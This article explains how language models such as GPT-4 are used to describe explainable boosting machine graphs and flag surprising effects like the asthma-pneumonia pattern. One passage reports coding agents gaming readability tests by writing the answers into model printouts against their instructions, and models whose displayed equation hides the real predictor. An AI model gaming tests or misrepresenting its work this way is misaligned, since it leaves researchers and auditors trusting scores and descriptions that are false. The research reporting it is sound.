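# Using language models to describe additive models and flag surprising effects

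## Additive models and what an auditor looks for in them

A generalized additive model (GAM), or additive model for short, predicts an outcome by adding a separate contribution from each input to a baseline. A model of hospital deaths might add something for the patient's age and subtract something for a normal temperature. Each contribution depends on only one input, so a person can draw it as a curve, called a component graph, and read off how much any value of that input raises or lowers the prediction. The baseline and the graphs make up the whole model. Computer scientists call this a glass-box model because a reader can follow its entire calculation without relying on an approximate explanation.

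Before a hospital or bank relies on an additive model, someone should check its graphs for effects that make no sense. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of this work. They give the language model the graphs as text and ask it to describe them, answer questions about them and warn of suspicious effects.

### The formula and its scale

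The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced additive models in the 1980s. The general form is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where y is the outcome, E[y] its expected value, x₁ to xₚ the inputs, each f the curve for one input, and β₀ the intercept, the baseline from which the sum starts. In logistic regression every f is a straight line; an additive model lets it bend or jump. Many recent models also include a few pair terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), each of which depends on two inputs at once. A reader can still see such a term whole, as a heat map.

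The link function g connects the sum to the expected outcome E[y]. For an outcome such as a price, g can leave its argument unchanged, so the sum is the prediction. When the outcome is yes or no, E[y] is a probability p, which must lie between 0 and 1, but the sum can take any value. The usual link is therefore the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and a total s corresponds to the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A total of 0 means 50%, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

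Take an invented model of whether a borrower will miss a repayment, with three inputs.

| Term | Contribution (log-odds) | Running total | Probability at that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| High existing debt | +0.90 | −1.30 | 21% |
| Ten years in the same job | −0.40 | −1.70 | 15% |
| One missed payment last year | +0.70 | −1.00 | 27% |

The prediction for this borrower is 27%. The debt contribution of +0.90 raised the probability by about 11 percentage points here, but it would raise the probability for a borrower at 50% by 21 points, to 71%. A contribution also can't be converted to a probability on its own. Putting +0.90 through the conversion formula without the intercept gives 71%, far above the 27% predicted for this borrower.

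Without a further rule, the split between intercept and curves would be arbitrary, because raising the whole debt curve by 1 and lowering the intercept by 1 would leave every prediction unchanged. The fitting software therefore shifts each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) explains that this centring does not affect the predictions but makes the intercept the model's average output on the log-odds scale. Zero on a component graph then means "average for these data", and a reader can take values above zero as raising the prediction and values below it as lowering it.

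### How an explainable boosting machine gets its graphs

Researchers have mostly paired language models with one kind of additive model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed and distributes in the open-source package InterpretML. Hsiao and colleagues describe how the software fits an EBM. It starts with a constant, the log-odds of the outcome in the training data, and then fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors. This tree uses only the first input, splits its range at one or two points and gives each part its own value. The software multiplies the tree by a small learning rate (Hsiao and colleagues use 0.01), adds it to the model, recalculates the errors and moves on to the second input. It cycles through all the inputs this way for up to several thousand rounds. Because each step is so small, the order of the inputs hardly matters. At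 the end, the software adds up all the trees for each input to get that input's curve. After that, it tests pairs of inputs against the remaining errors, keeps the most promising ones and fits them in the same way.

A tree with one split is flat on either side of the split, so a sum of such trees is flat except where one of them jumps. Each graph of an EBM is therefore a step function, equivalent to a lookup table. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* describes a toy model in which the cut points 7.5 and 8.5 divide an input into three bins with one score each. The scores in the table are the same as those on the graph. Missing values have their own bin.

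The default procedure no longer follows this rotation strictly. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, releases since February 2024 also use greedy steps, which depart from the fixed order, and start with smoothing rounds that set the basic shape of each curve. Both additions can improve accuracy and change the graphs, so two analysts with the same data may see different curves if they use different versions of the package.

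To produce the shaded band around a curve, the software repeats the whole fit on different subsamples of the data, 16 times by default, then averages the curves and uses their standard deviation to show the uncertainty. Where there are few data points, the curves tend to differ more and the band widens. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ask how different a prediction would be if we collected a new dataset and retrained the model. They regard resampling as a slow and "only heuristically justified" way to answer this. Their own method takes a moving average of the trees instead of the sum used in an ordinary EBM, which lets them derive confidence intervals that hold, under stated assumptions, as the dataset grows. Both kinds of band measure noise in the estimate, so an auditor can't use them to detect a dangerous conclusion when the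 data are plentiful and the estimate is stable.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models tested. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor.) The project still chose logistic regression.

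The reason was that a less accurate but readable program, trained on the same data, had learned the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the team took this to the doctors at its next meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors considered asthma a serious risk, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which was effective enough that fewer of them died. A model that used the pattern to decide who could safely stay at home would have turned away the kind of patients who had survived because hospitals admitted them.

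Accuracy scores could not have exposed the problem with predicting a low risk for asthmatic patients. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients and had received the same kind of care, so the asthmatic patients among them also did well. The low-risk predictions were therefore correct, and a model that rated asthma as dangerous would have scored worse. The score measured how well the model predicted outcomes under existing treatment, but the hospital needed to know how patients would fare without that treatment.

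The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it. They worried about other patterns the networks might have learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also get aggressive treatment, so a network might rate pregnancy as protective without anyone noticing.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model with pair terms, the direct forerunner of today's EBM. Their data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The model consisted of 56 graphs, 46 for single inputs and 10 for pairs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). The graphs showed the asthma effect and two others that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because such patients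 seek and receive care sooner.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, analysed pneumonia records from 78 American hospitals. They found that patients with asthma had 20% lower odds of death (about −0.22 in log-odds), and that patients with a history of chest pain had more than 30% lower odds. These estimates were stable and did not depend on the algorithm, so a reader who trusted every effect with a narrow uncertainty band would have trusted these.

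In many cases, a readable model is nearly as accurate as a less readable one. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reproduces benchmarks for income, heart disease and credit fraud in which the EBM equals or beats XGBoost, a popular and much less readable method. But the EBM did worse when Hsiao and colleagues predicted where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, with an AUC of 0.88 compared with 0.92 for XGBoost.

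### Searching by eye and by statistical test

Odd graphs have many causes besides medical treatment. In the 2015 pneumonia model, risk was high at very low and very high heart rates and flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found no patient with a recorded rate in that range, although the graph had looked reasonable. The records used 0 for any rate that was normal or unmeasured, which covered 91% of patients. The graph for age had small jumps at 67 and 86 and a dip after 100. The researchers suggested that retirement and a change of insurance might explain the first jump, had no firm explanation for the second, and attributed the dip to noise, since few patients were over 95 and the error bars there were wide.

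The earthquake model's error had a different cause. The model predicted less sliding where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres down, although engineers expect shallow water to make sliding more likely. Hsiao and colleagues found only 21 such sites in the training data, and the ground had slid at two of them. They suspect that soil type, which was not among the model's inputs, explains why the others did not slide.

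Each of these finds required someone who knew the subject well enough to recognize an odd shape and who then went back to the data. A graph shows exactly how the model uses an input, but it only suggests what is true in the world. Caruana and colleagues list overfitting, correlation with other inputs, interactions, unmeasured causes and real phenomena as possible sources of a given detail, and they add that adding or removing one input and retraining would change some of the other graphs. An auditor can also find a flaw in the graphs only if the model has captured it. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared fitting methods and found that additive models that used only a few inputs could miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. It found tree-based models the most trustworthy.

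An auditor can read a few dozen graphs by eye, though slowly. The same 2015 paper included a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. The researchers gave up on examining the full model and looked at the six largest contributions for each of three patients. They recommend sorting graphs by importance when experts cannot look at them all. Sorting helps, but an effect that is serious for a small group can rank low when graphs are sorted by average importance.

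Lengerich and colleagues tried to automate part of the search. Their study, first circulated in 2022 as *Death by Round Numbers*, starts from the habit of treating patients at memorable thresholds, such as a level of 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney trouble. Underlying biological risk presumably changes smoothly, but if treatment begins at a threshold, the observed risk may drop suddenly there, or climb to a peak and then fall as patients get sicker and receive more help. The researchers wrote one test for each of these two shapes.

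To test for a jump, they replace the step at a threshold with a straight line between the neighbouring values and compare the two versions:

T = ℓ(f) − ℓ(f̃)

Here f is the stepped curve, f̃ the straightened one, and ℓ the log-likelihood, which measures how well a curve fits the observed outcomes. A clearly positive T is evidence of a real jump. To test for a peak, they calculate the slope around each threshold, keep only its sign, and apply changepoint detection, which locates where the pattern in a sequence changes. They ignore valleys because a valley usually marks a healthy range with danger on both sides. They estimate the uncertainty of both tests by refitting on 100 resamples of the data.

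In recent intensive-care records from one hospital, risk was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels, while the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. This pattern supports the explanation that treatment lowers the risk, although the researchers say that prospective studies would be needed to prove causation.

Tests like these find only the shapes that someone thought to specify, so neither could have caught the asthma effect. Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its graph has no peak and no run of steps to straighten. The graph is odd because of its direction, and recognizing that requires knowing that asthma is dangerous.

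Language models can apply that sort of background knowledge to any number of graphs. In 2023 Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, used their software package TalkToEBM to pass the graphs of a pneumonia model to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked it for effects that contradicted expectation. They acknowledged that GPT-4, despite its wider scope, lacked the partial control over the rate of false discoveries that earlier hand-designed tests had offered. One of the surprises it reported, about the blood protein albumin, was so vague that it could refer to three different parts of the curve, and the researchers called for ways to verify such statements before users see them. The additive model is still readable, but a person who works from the summary no longer reads it directly. It is unclear whether a language model's broad knowledge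 and capacity to examine many graphs help the audit more than the inability to inspect its reasoning harms it.

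## Turning the component graphs into text

Each graph of an EBM is a step function, so a list of intervals with a value for each interval reproduces it exactly. A language model can therefore receive the whole graph as text. Lengerich and colleagues used this property to build TalkToEBM, which converts the graphs to text, writes the prompts and can send them to a language model such as GPT-4.

### From a curve to a list of intervals

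The package's public page, *TalkToEBM*, demonstrates the steps on Spaceship Titanic, a fictional dataset from the competition website Kaggle. The task is to predict which passengers vanished into another dimension. The user first calls a function that extracts one graph from the fitted model, then another that turns the graph into text. For a passenger's home planet, the slightly shortened result is:

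```
Feature Name: HomePlanet (categorical)
Means:        {"Earth": -0.3246, "Europa": 0.5678, "Mars": 0.1713}
Lower Bounds: {"Earth": -0.354,  "Europa": 0.5116, "Mars": 0.1256}
Upper Bounds: {"Earth": -0.2952, "Europa": 0.624,  "Mars": 0.2171}
```

The means are the heights of the graph in log-odds, and the bounds are its 95% confidence interval. For a continuous input, the text lists intervals instead of planets. Passengers who spent up to 36.5 at the ship's spa get +0.517, those who spent between 36.5 and 117.5 get +0.212, and the list ends at −5.917 for those who spent more than 3,978.

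Such lists grow quickly. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, print the complete text for age in a model of survival on the real Titanic. It has 31 intervals, each with a mean and two bounds, so 93 numbers describe one input. Some neighbouring steps hardly differ: the contribution is 0.047 for ages 36.25 to 36.75 and 0.038 for ages 36.75 to 37.5. TalkToEBM can remove such small variations. The user sets the degree of simplification and a maximum length in tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. In one case Lengerich and colleagues aimed for at most 2,000 tokens, and they report that simplification often shortens the text greatly without significantly changing the shape of the graph. They also round the numbers, which may improve accuracy as well as shorten the text, since GPT-4's misreadings in Bordt and colleagues'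 tests were often on graphs that needed many decimal places.

The procedure removes small steps regardless of their cause. The jumps at 67 and 86 in the age graph of the 2015 pneumonia model were small, and so are some of the drops where doctors begin treatment. An auditor looking for such thresholds should simplify the graph only slightly or run a statistical test on the original curve.

The user can add descriptions of the dataset and the vertical axis. In an example on the package page, GPT-4 received only the HomePlanet graph and reported effects on an unnamed "dependent variable". It called the negative value for Earth surprising, although it had no information about what the model predicted. When it received the same graph with both descriptions, it correctly related the values to the chance of vanishing. It no longer called the value for Earth surprising, and speculated that people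 from Earth might have better protection. This is a single example, but it suggests that an auditor should check the accompanying text as carefully as the numbers.

The axis description is easy to get wrong. Bordt and colleagues' published Titanic prompt describes the values as contributions to "logprobs", but they are contributions to log-odds. The format also omits the intercept, so a language model given only this text cannot convert a contribution into a probability.

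### One graph at a time

Bordt and colleagues give the full sequence of prompts. They begin by instructing the language model to act as an expert statistician and to combine the graph, the dataset description and its own knowledge of the world. After providing the dataset description and one encoded graph, they ask for the general pattern, then for any surprising or counterintuitive regions and what might have caused them, and finally for a summary of at most seven sentences. The early requests make the language model work through the details before summarizing them.

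The software repeats this for every input. It then starts a new query that contains only the summaries and a measure of each input's importance, and asks for a description of the whole additive model. The language model no longer has the graphs at this stage, so it cannot recover details that the earlier summaries left out or correct details they got wrong. For the pneumonia data, which has 46 inputs, it works from at most 322 sentences.

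Lengerich and colleagues chose this design because a whole model could be too long for GPT-4's context window (the amount of text it could take in at once). Even after simplification, the text of the pneumonia model came to 43,592 tokens, and the window held at most about 32,000 at the time. The longest single graph took only 2,345 tokens. The researchers also doubted that a language model would attend equally to every part of a very long prompt.

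The length of the graphs as text is no longer much of a constraint. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 examine small neural networks for radiotherapy, with about 128,000 tokens available for a single reply, nearly three times the length of the whole pneumonia model. An auditor can now put every graph into one prompt and ask the language model to compare them directly, but this may not improve the answers. Bordt and colleagues left open how performance changes as graphs become more complex, and a prompt that fits can still require more arithmetic than a language model can do reliably without a tool.

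### What separate graphs leave out

TalkToEBM's format covers continuous, categorical and yes-or-no inputs, one at a time, but not pair terms, which need a table with one input along each side. A correct description of a single graph can therefore mislead. Suppose the invented loan model from the previous section also had a pair term that added 0.60 for borrowers with both high debt and ten years in the same job. The graph for employment would still show −0.40 at ten years, and a language model would describe long employment as lowering the predicted risk. For borrowers with high debt, the two terms together would raise the predicted risk by 0.20. A longer context window leaves room for pair terms, but a table with 30 intervals on each side has 900 cells, which a language model has to read together with the two single graphs.

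Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If two inputs carry almost the same information, an additive model can give one a contribution of 0.6 and the other nothing, or give each 0.3, and make nearly the same predictions. A language model that reads the graphs separately would report one strong effect and one irrelevant input in the first case, and two modest effects in the second. Putting both graphs in the same prompt does not solve this, because neither graph shows the correlation, so the auditor has to calculate it from the data and add it to the prompt.

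The text also doesn't include the number of people behind each value. Lengerich and colleagues mark the training patients along the horizontal axis in their plots for human readers, but GPT-4 had no such marks. When it suggested that an odd drop at high creatinine levels might reflect a shortage of patients, it could infer this only from the wide confidence intervals. Counts would be a useful addition, as shown by the flat region in the 2015 heart-rate graph, where the records included no patients.

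The software centres each curve vertically on zero by default, but some experts prefer to set each curve's lowest point to zero. This choice does not affect the predictions. In quick experiments, though, Lengerich and colleagues found that it somewhat changed the language model's explanations. When a graph had both positive and negative values, the language model often described regions as adding to or subtracting from risk and focused less on the curve's relative shape.

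GPT-4's summary of the breathing-rate graph is an example. According to the summary, rates of 32 or less decrease the likelihood of death and higher rates increase it. If the graph were shifted so that its lowest value was zero, no rate would appear to decrease the likelihood of death, although the difference between patients with slow and fast breathing would be unchanged. Lengerich and colleagues do not report how often this happens, but they have seen people new to EBM plots do the same. An auditor can test for it with little effort by encoding a graph at two heights and discarding any claim that appears in only one description.

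### Models designed for a language model to read

TalkToEBM starts with a model made for human readers and aims to describe it well in text. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, instead searched for models whose printed form a language model can easily use. They gave a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) a Python file containing a simple prediction model. The agent repeatedly changed the code and measured the new model's accuracy on 65 datasets and its readability on a set of tests. Nine runs with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex produced 467 models, which the researchers compared with 16 standard ones, including the EBM.

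Each readability test starts with artificial data from a known formula. In one example the formula is y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and the printout of the fitted linear model reads y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. A language model receives only the printout and a question, such as what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. A program compares the answer with the correct one, within a numerical tolerance. The 200 tests cover the importance of inputs, single predictions, the effect of a change, the input needed to reach a given output, the structure of the model, and predictions from more complicated functions. The coding agents could use 43 tests during the search, and the researchers held back the other 157.

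With GPT-4o answering the questions, the EBM passed 49% of the held-back tests. Two additive models from the search, SmartAdditive and HingeGAM, passed 69% and 78%. SmartAdditive smooths each curve and prints it as a single coefficient if a straight line fits well, and as a table of intervals if not. Ordinary linear regression, which prints one short equation, also passed 69%. The two models from the search predicted better than linear regression, with similar or higher readability.

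The 49% is the score for one printout of an EBM, possibly a poor one. When Singh and colleagues repeated the 43 development tests with the newer GPT-5.4, the EBM's score fell to about zero. They explain that such drops often occurred because GPT-5.4 correctly declined to answer when the printout lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. An encoding that lists every interval, like TalkToEBM's, would supply much of the information needed for the tests, but they did not include one in their comparison. Scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both correlated strongly with those from GPT-4o (0.83 and 0.85, respectively). When the researchers ran a full search with GPT-5.4 as the evaluator, the best new models reached 71% to 73%, only slightly above linear regression.

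A model can also score highly while printing only part of its calculation. HingeEBM passed 71% of the held-back tests and predicted almost as well as the most accurate standard model. It fits a set of bent lines and, where enough error remains, adds an EBM to correct it. The printout omits the EBM and reduces the bent lines to one straight-line equation under the heading "Ridge Regression", the name of another method. In the researchers' example, one input's true effect has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above it, but the printout gives a single slope of 1.54. At an input of −2, the true contribution is −0.6 and the printed equation gives about −3.1. According to the researchers, the hidden EBM captures the bend, so a person who checks only the equation does not see how the model makes its predictions. Eight of the ten models they examined closely had a display designed separately from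 the predictor, which removes the main advantage of a glass-box model for an auditor.

Singh and colleagues also found outright gaming. Some of the new models, especially those from Codex at its highest effort setting, scored far better on the development tests than on the held-back ones. When the researchers inspected the printouts, they often found the answers to development tests written directly into the text, which the agent's instructions forbade. Without these models, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.65. The researchers suggest hiding the questions from the agent in future.

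They also tested whether the new models help with a complete data analysis. BLADE is a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and a reference analysis by experts. Four agents answered the questions, first with standard tools and then with a package containing ten of the new models. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

| Agent | Standard tools | With the new models | Gain |
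|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

Pointing the two Copilot agents and Codex to InterpretML in the same words raised their scores by only 2% to 3%, so emphasizing a particular package explains little of the gain. The gain was smallest for the strongest agent, which suggests that newer systems may need less help from the format. BLADE rates the finished analysis but does not measure whether the agent described its fitted model correctly, which an auditor needs to know.

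### Querying the model through code

A language model that can run code does not have to do the arithmetic from a printout. It can call the prediction function with inputs of its choice, as any user with query access could. For an additive model without pair terms this recovers the graphs directly. If the program changes one input from a to a′ and holds the others fixed, the prediction in log-odds changes by exactly f(a′) − f(a), the difference between two points on that input's graph. To look for a pair term, the program varies two inputs and calculates

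C = F(a′, b′) − F(a′, b) − F(a, b′) + F(a, b)

where F is the predicted log-odds with all other inputs fixed. The single-input contributions cancel, so C is zero if the two inputs act separately. In the loan example, comparing high with low debt and ten years with one year in the job gives C = 0.60, the pair effect that the separate graphs omitted.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, compared reading neural networks with querying them, using networks that predicted death after a brain haemorrhage. They simulated the patients and planted relationships in the data, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6, so they knew what a correct description should contain. GPT-6 Astra either received the network's weights (its internal numbers) in the prompt with no tools, or ran code in a calculator. Some versions of the calculator held the weights, and others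 returned only the network's predictions.

Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights. On networks of 3,457 weights, still short enough for a prompt, it found a planted interaction in only one of three attempts under the same instruction. According to its replies, it could not carry out the calculations it had planned. It had worked out how the network behaved around one typical patient and applied that to everyone. With the calculator, it found the relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted. It did as well in the 18 attempts with access only to predictions as it did with the weights.

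The result suggests that calculations across many terms should go to code. It does not show that GPT-6 Astra would fail on the text of an additive model. An EBM's graphs are much easier to read than a network's weights, because each number already has a meaning. When Liu and Yang planted a bias against one group of patients, Astra identified the group in all six attempts with the calculator. A script without a language model found a close approximation in under a second, though the researchers had designed it knowing what form the bias took. When they had planted nothing, Astra still listed three to eight unexpected relationships each time. These were real, correctly measured irregularities in the networks, but they came from noise in the training data.

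Results also depend on who chooses the queries. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to work out hidden rules from inputs and outputs. The rules were short list-processing programs, artificial languages, and an equation from economics. With randomly chosen examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, while a statistical method based on Bayesian inference kept improving with up to 100. GPT-4o did better when it could choose further queries itself, but still fell short of Bayesian inference. When it failed with random examples, it had often invented needlessly complicated rules (17 of 20 inspected failures on the programs) or overlooked evidence it had been given (16 of 20 on the equation).

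GPT-4o did worse when Geng and colleagues gave it the results of its earlier queries as a finished list than when it had chosen the queries one by one, so the benefit did not come only from better data. The same list helped another language model, Llama 3.3, little more than random examples did. GPT-4o is far weaker than current models, and in these tests it could query the system but had no calculator for analysing the results. Still, the experiment suggests that a saved table of predictions is a poor substitute for live access, and that a second language model reviewing an audit should run its own queries.

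A text list of intervals includes every step in a curve, but a program that queries the model at ages five years apart can miss a spike that lasts one year. Finer spacing solves this for one input but requires many more queries for combinations of several. Queries also don't show which kinds of patients are in the data, so a program can query the model about a 20-year-old with the medical history of an 80-year-old and get a precise answer even though no such patient exists.

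Query access is most useful when the model's internals are unavailable or when a text version of its graphs would leave out pair terms. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026), a later study of models fitted to data from real patients, included an EBM with up to ten pair terms and let the language model use products of two inputs in its description. An auditor who has the EBM can give the language model both the graphs as text, which show the exact location of each step, and query access to the prediction function, for checking how the terms combine.

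## Asking for descriptions and checking how accurately graphs are read

A language model that receives a graph as text can still misread it. Bordt and colleagues measured how often this happened, using 31 graphs from additive models of six datasets, including the pneumonia records, both Titanic datasets and California house prices. They asked the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 questions with definite answers.

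### Reading values, directions and jumps

The simplest task was to read the graph's value at a random point on the horizontal axis, such as 3.528. The language model only had to find the interval containing the point and copy the number next to it. Another task was to decide whether a graph was monotone, meaning that it never falls or never rises. Bordt and colleagues used every graph both as fitted and upside down, which gave them 12 monotone graphs and 50 others. The hardest task was to find the largest jump between neighbouring intervals. For a graph with 31 intervals, this takes 30 subtractions and a comparison of the results. The researchers had the language model list several important jumps before choosing the largest.

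| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a value | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognizing a monotone graph | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Finding the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also labeled 9 of the 50 other graphs monotone, so only 11 of the 20 graphs it labeled monotone actually were. Bordt and colleagues consider most of the nine errors "honest mistakes" because the graphs were almost monotone. Ignoring a slight dip matters little in a general summary, but an auditor may be looking for such a dip, for example at a level where doctors begin treatment.

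GPT-4 read 85% of the values correctly. A description of a graph usually depends on several values, and if each reading had an independent 85% chance of being right, ten readings would all be right only about one time in five. But the errors were often on graphs with many decimal places, so descriptions were probably more reliable than this for simple graphs and less reliable for complicated ones. GPT-3.5 could hardly do the tasks, although the researchers note that its failure to read values may be partly due to the prompt.

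Both systems are now old. For a somewhat newer one, GPT-4o, the readability tests of Singh and colleagues give pass rates by type of question, pooled over the printouts of several hundred models. These are some of the results on the held-back tests:

| Question about the printed model | Passed |
|---|---|
| Which input has the most influence? | 88% |
| How does the prediction change if one input changes by one unit? | 88% |
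| At what value of an input does the prediction cross a given level? | 81% |
| In which direction does the prediction move with a given input? | 56% |
| Which value of an input gives the highest prediction? | 33% |
| What does the model predict when its intercept is not zero? | 26% |
| Which input has no effect? | 7% |

Some low scores are due to the tests rather than GPT-4o. Each row covers only two or three tests, and some printouts omit the number needed to answer the question. Singh and colleagues also graded some answers against the formula behind the artificial data instead of the fitted model, so they could mark a correct reading of a badly fitted model as wrong. The scores also don't follow an obvious order of difficulty. GPT-4o passed 29% of the tests that asked for a prediction from two to four inputs, but 90% of those with seven to nine inputs.

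Reading numbers and describing the shape they form are separate skills. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave language models a few points from an unknown function. The models' predictions for other points could follow a simple pattern, such as a straight line, but the models did not reliably name that pattern when asked for the overall trend. The problem may be smaller with EBM graphs, because their text leaves no gaps to fill, but a high score for reading single values still does not guarantee a correct description of the curve.

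### A large jump that may be noise

A correct reading can also mislead. The age graph from Bordt and colleagues' model of survival on the Titanic is a good example, because they print all of its values and confidence bounds. These are its four largest jumps, in log-odds, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Age | Value before | Value after | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.308 (−2.464 to 1.848) | 0.839 (−0.518 to 2.196) | +1.147 |
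| 43 | 0.086 (−0.467 to 0.639) | −0.930 (−2.148 to 0.288) | −1.016 |
| 17.5 | 0.904 (−0.314 to 2.122) | 0.035 (−0.405 to 0.475) | −0.869 |
| 47.5 | −1.132 (−2.242 to −0.023) | −0.301 (−0.490 to −0.112) | +0.831 |

The correct answer in the jump test is age 2.5. A jump of 1.147 multiplies the odds by about 3.1, so a language model could accurately report that, according to the additive model, a child's odds of survival more than tripled at that age.

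The confidence intervals on the two sides of this jump overlap so much that a flat line at 0.5 would pass through both. Overlap alone does not prove that a jump is noise, since two estimates can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap a little. A rough calculation gives a better idea. The intervals extend 2.156 and 1.357 on either side of their estimates. If the two errors were independent, the uncertainty of the jump would be

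√(2.156² + 1.357²) ≈ 2.55

and its 95% interval would run from about −1.4 to +3.7. The data would then be compatible with a large rise at that age, no change, or a fall.

The errors may not be independent, because neighbouring parts of the curve can move up and down together from one refit to the next. An auditor can avoid assuming independence by measuring the jump in each refitted curve and checking how much it varies. A language model cannot do this from TalkToEBM's text, which contains only the average heights and their bounds. Another approach, from *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023), is to take many additive models that fit the data almost equally well and calculate what proportion have the jump. If most of them lack it, the jump is probably an accident of fitting.

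The rest of the age graph is also uncertain. The intervals on the two sides overlap at all 30 steps. Passengers aged 2.5 to 17.5 have values from 0.84 to 0.91, which fits the policy of saving women and children first, but the bounds for these ages include zero. The bounds exclude zero for some ages in the twenties and thirties, where the values are positive, and for most ages above 44.5, where the values are negative. If a language model reported that children were more likely to survive, a reader would have little reason to ask about the bounds, because the description would match both the central values and the history of the disaster.

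### A contribution mistaken for a probability

Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the age graph of their pneumonia model: "What would be the average risk of a 82-year old patient?" GPT-4 found the right interval, from 81.5 to 85.5 years, and the right contribution, 0.29. It then applied the conversion formula to this number alone:

1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·²⁹) ≈ 57.2%

GPT-4 concluded that an 82-year-old had on average a 57.2% probability of dying from pneumonia. The researchers called the answer correct because the interval and the arithmetic were right. But GPT-4 calculated the probability from 0.29, which is only the contribution of age, and left out the intercept.

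The death rate in the data gives an estimate of the missing number. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, counted patients as dead if they died in hospital within 60 days, and as alive if the hospital discharged or transferred them. By this definition, 1,542 of the 14,199 patients died, or 10.86%. The log-odds of that rate are log(0.1086/0.8914) ≈ −2.11. Adding the contribution of age gives −2.11 + 0.29 = −1.82, which corresponds to a probability of about 14%, a quarter of GPT-4's figure.

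The 14% is an approximation. An EBM's intercept is the average of the predicted log-odds, which differs from the log-odds of the average risk. For two patients with risks of 2% and 20%, for instance, the average log-odds are −2.64, but the log-odds of their average risk are −2.09. The true intercept is therefore probably somewhat lower than −2.11, so the estimate would be too high. The calculation also assumes that an 82-year-old is average in every other way, but people that age probably have more other diseases than the average patient, so the estimate would be too low. Neither correction is likely to bring the answer close to 57%.

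GPT-4's method, which leaves out the intercept, gives clearly wrong results for other ages. In the 2015 model of the same data, Caruana and colleagues found a contribution of −0.27 for patients under 50 and positive contributions from about 70 upwards. By this method, the youngest patients would have a 43% chance of dying and everyone much over 70 would be more likely to die than to survive, although nine out of ten patients in the data survived. The 2015 paper explains the correct procedure and gives a baseline of about −2.2.

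GPT-4 made the same mistake when the researchers asked for the average increase in risk over five years of age. It compared the interval from 77.5 to 80.5 years, where the contribution is 0.216, with the interval from 81.5 to 85.5, converted both contributions to probabilities, and reported a rise from 53.8% to 57.2%, or 3.4 percentage points. Lengerich and colleagues judged this answer "factually correct but incomplete" because GPT-4 had compared two parts of the graph instead of calculating an average over the whole graph. But the answer also contains an arithmetic error, since 0.216 converts to 55.4%, not 53.8%. Correcting this reduces the rise to 1.8 points, and including the estimated intercept reduces it further to about 0.9, from 13.1% to 14.0%.

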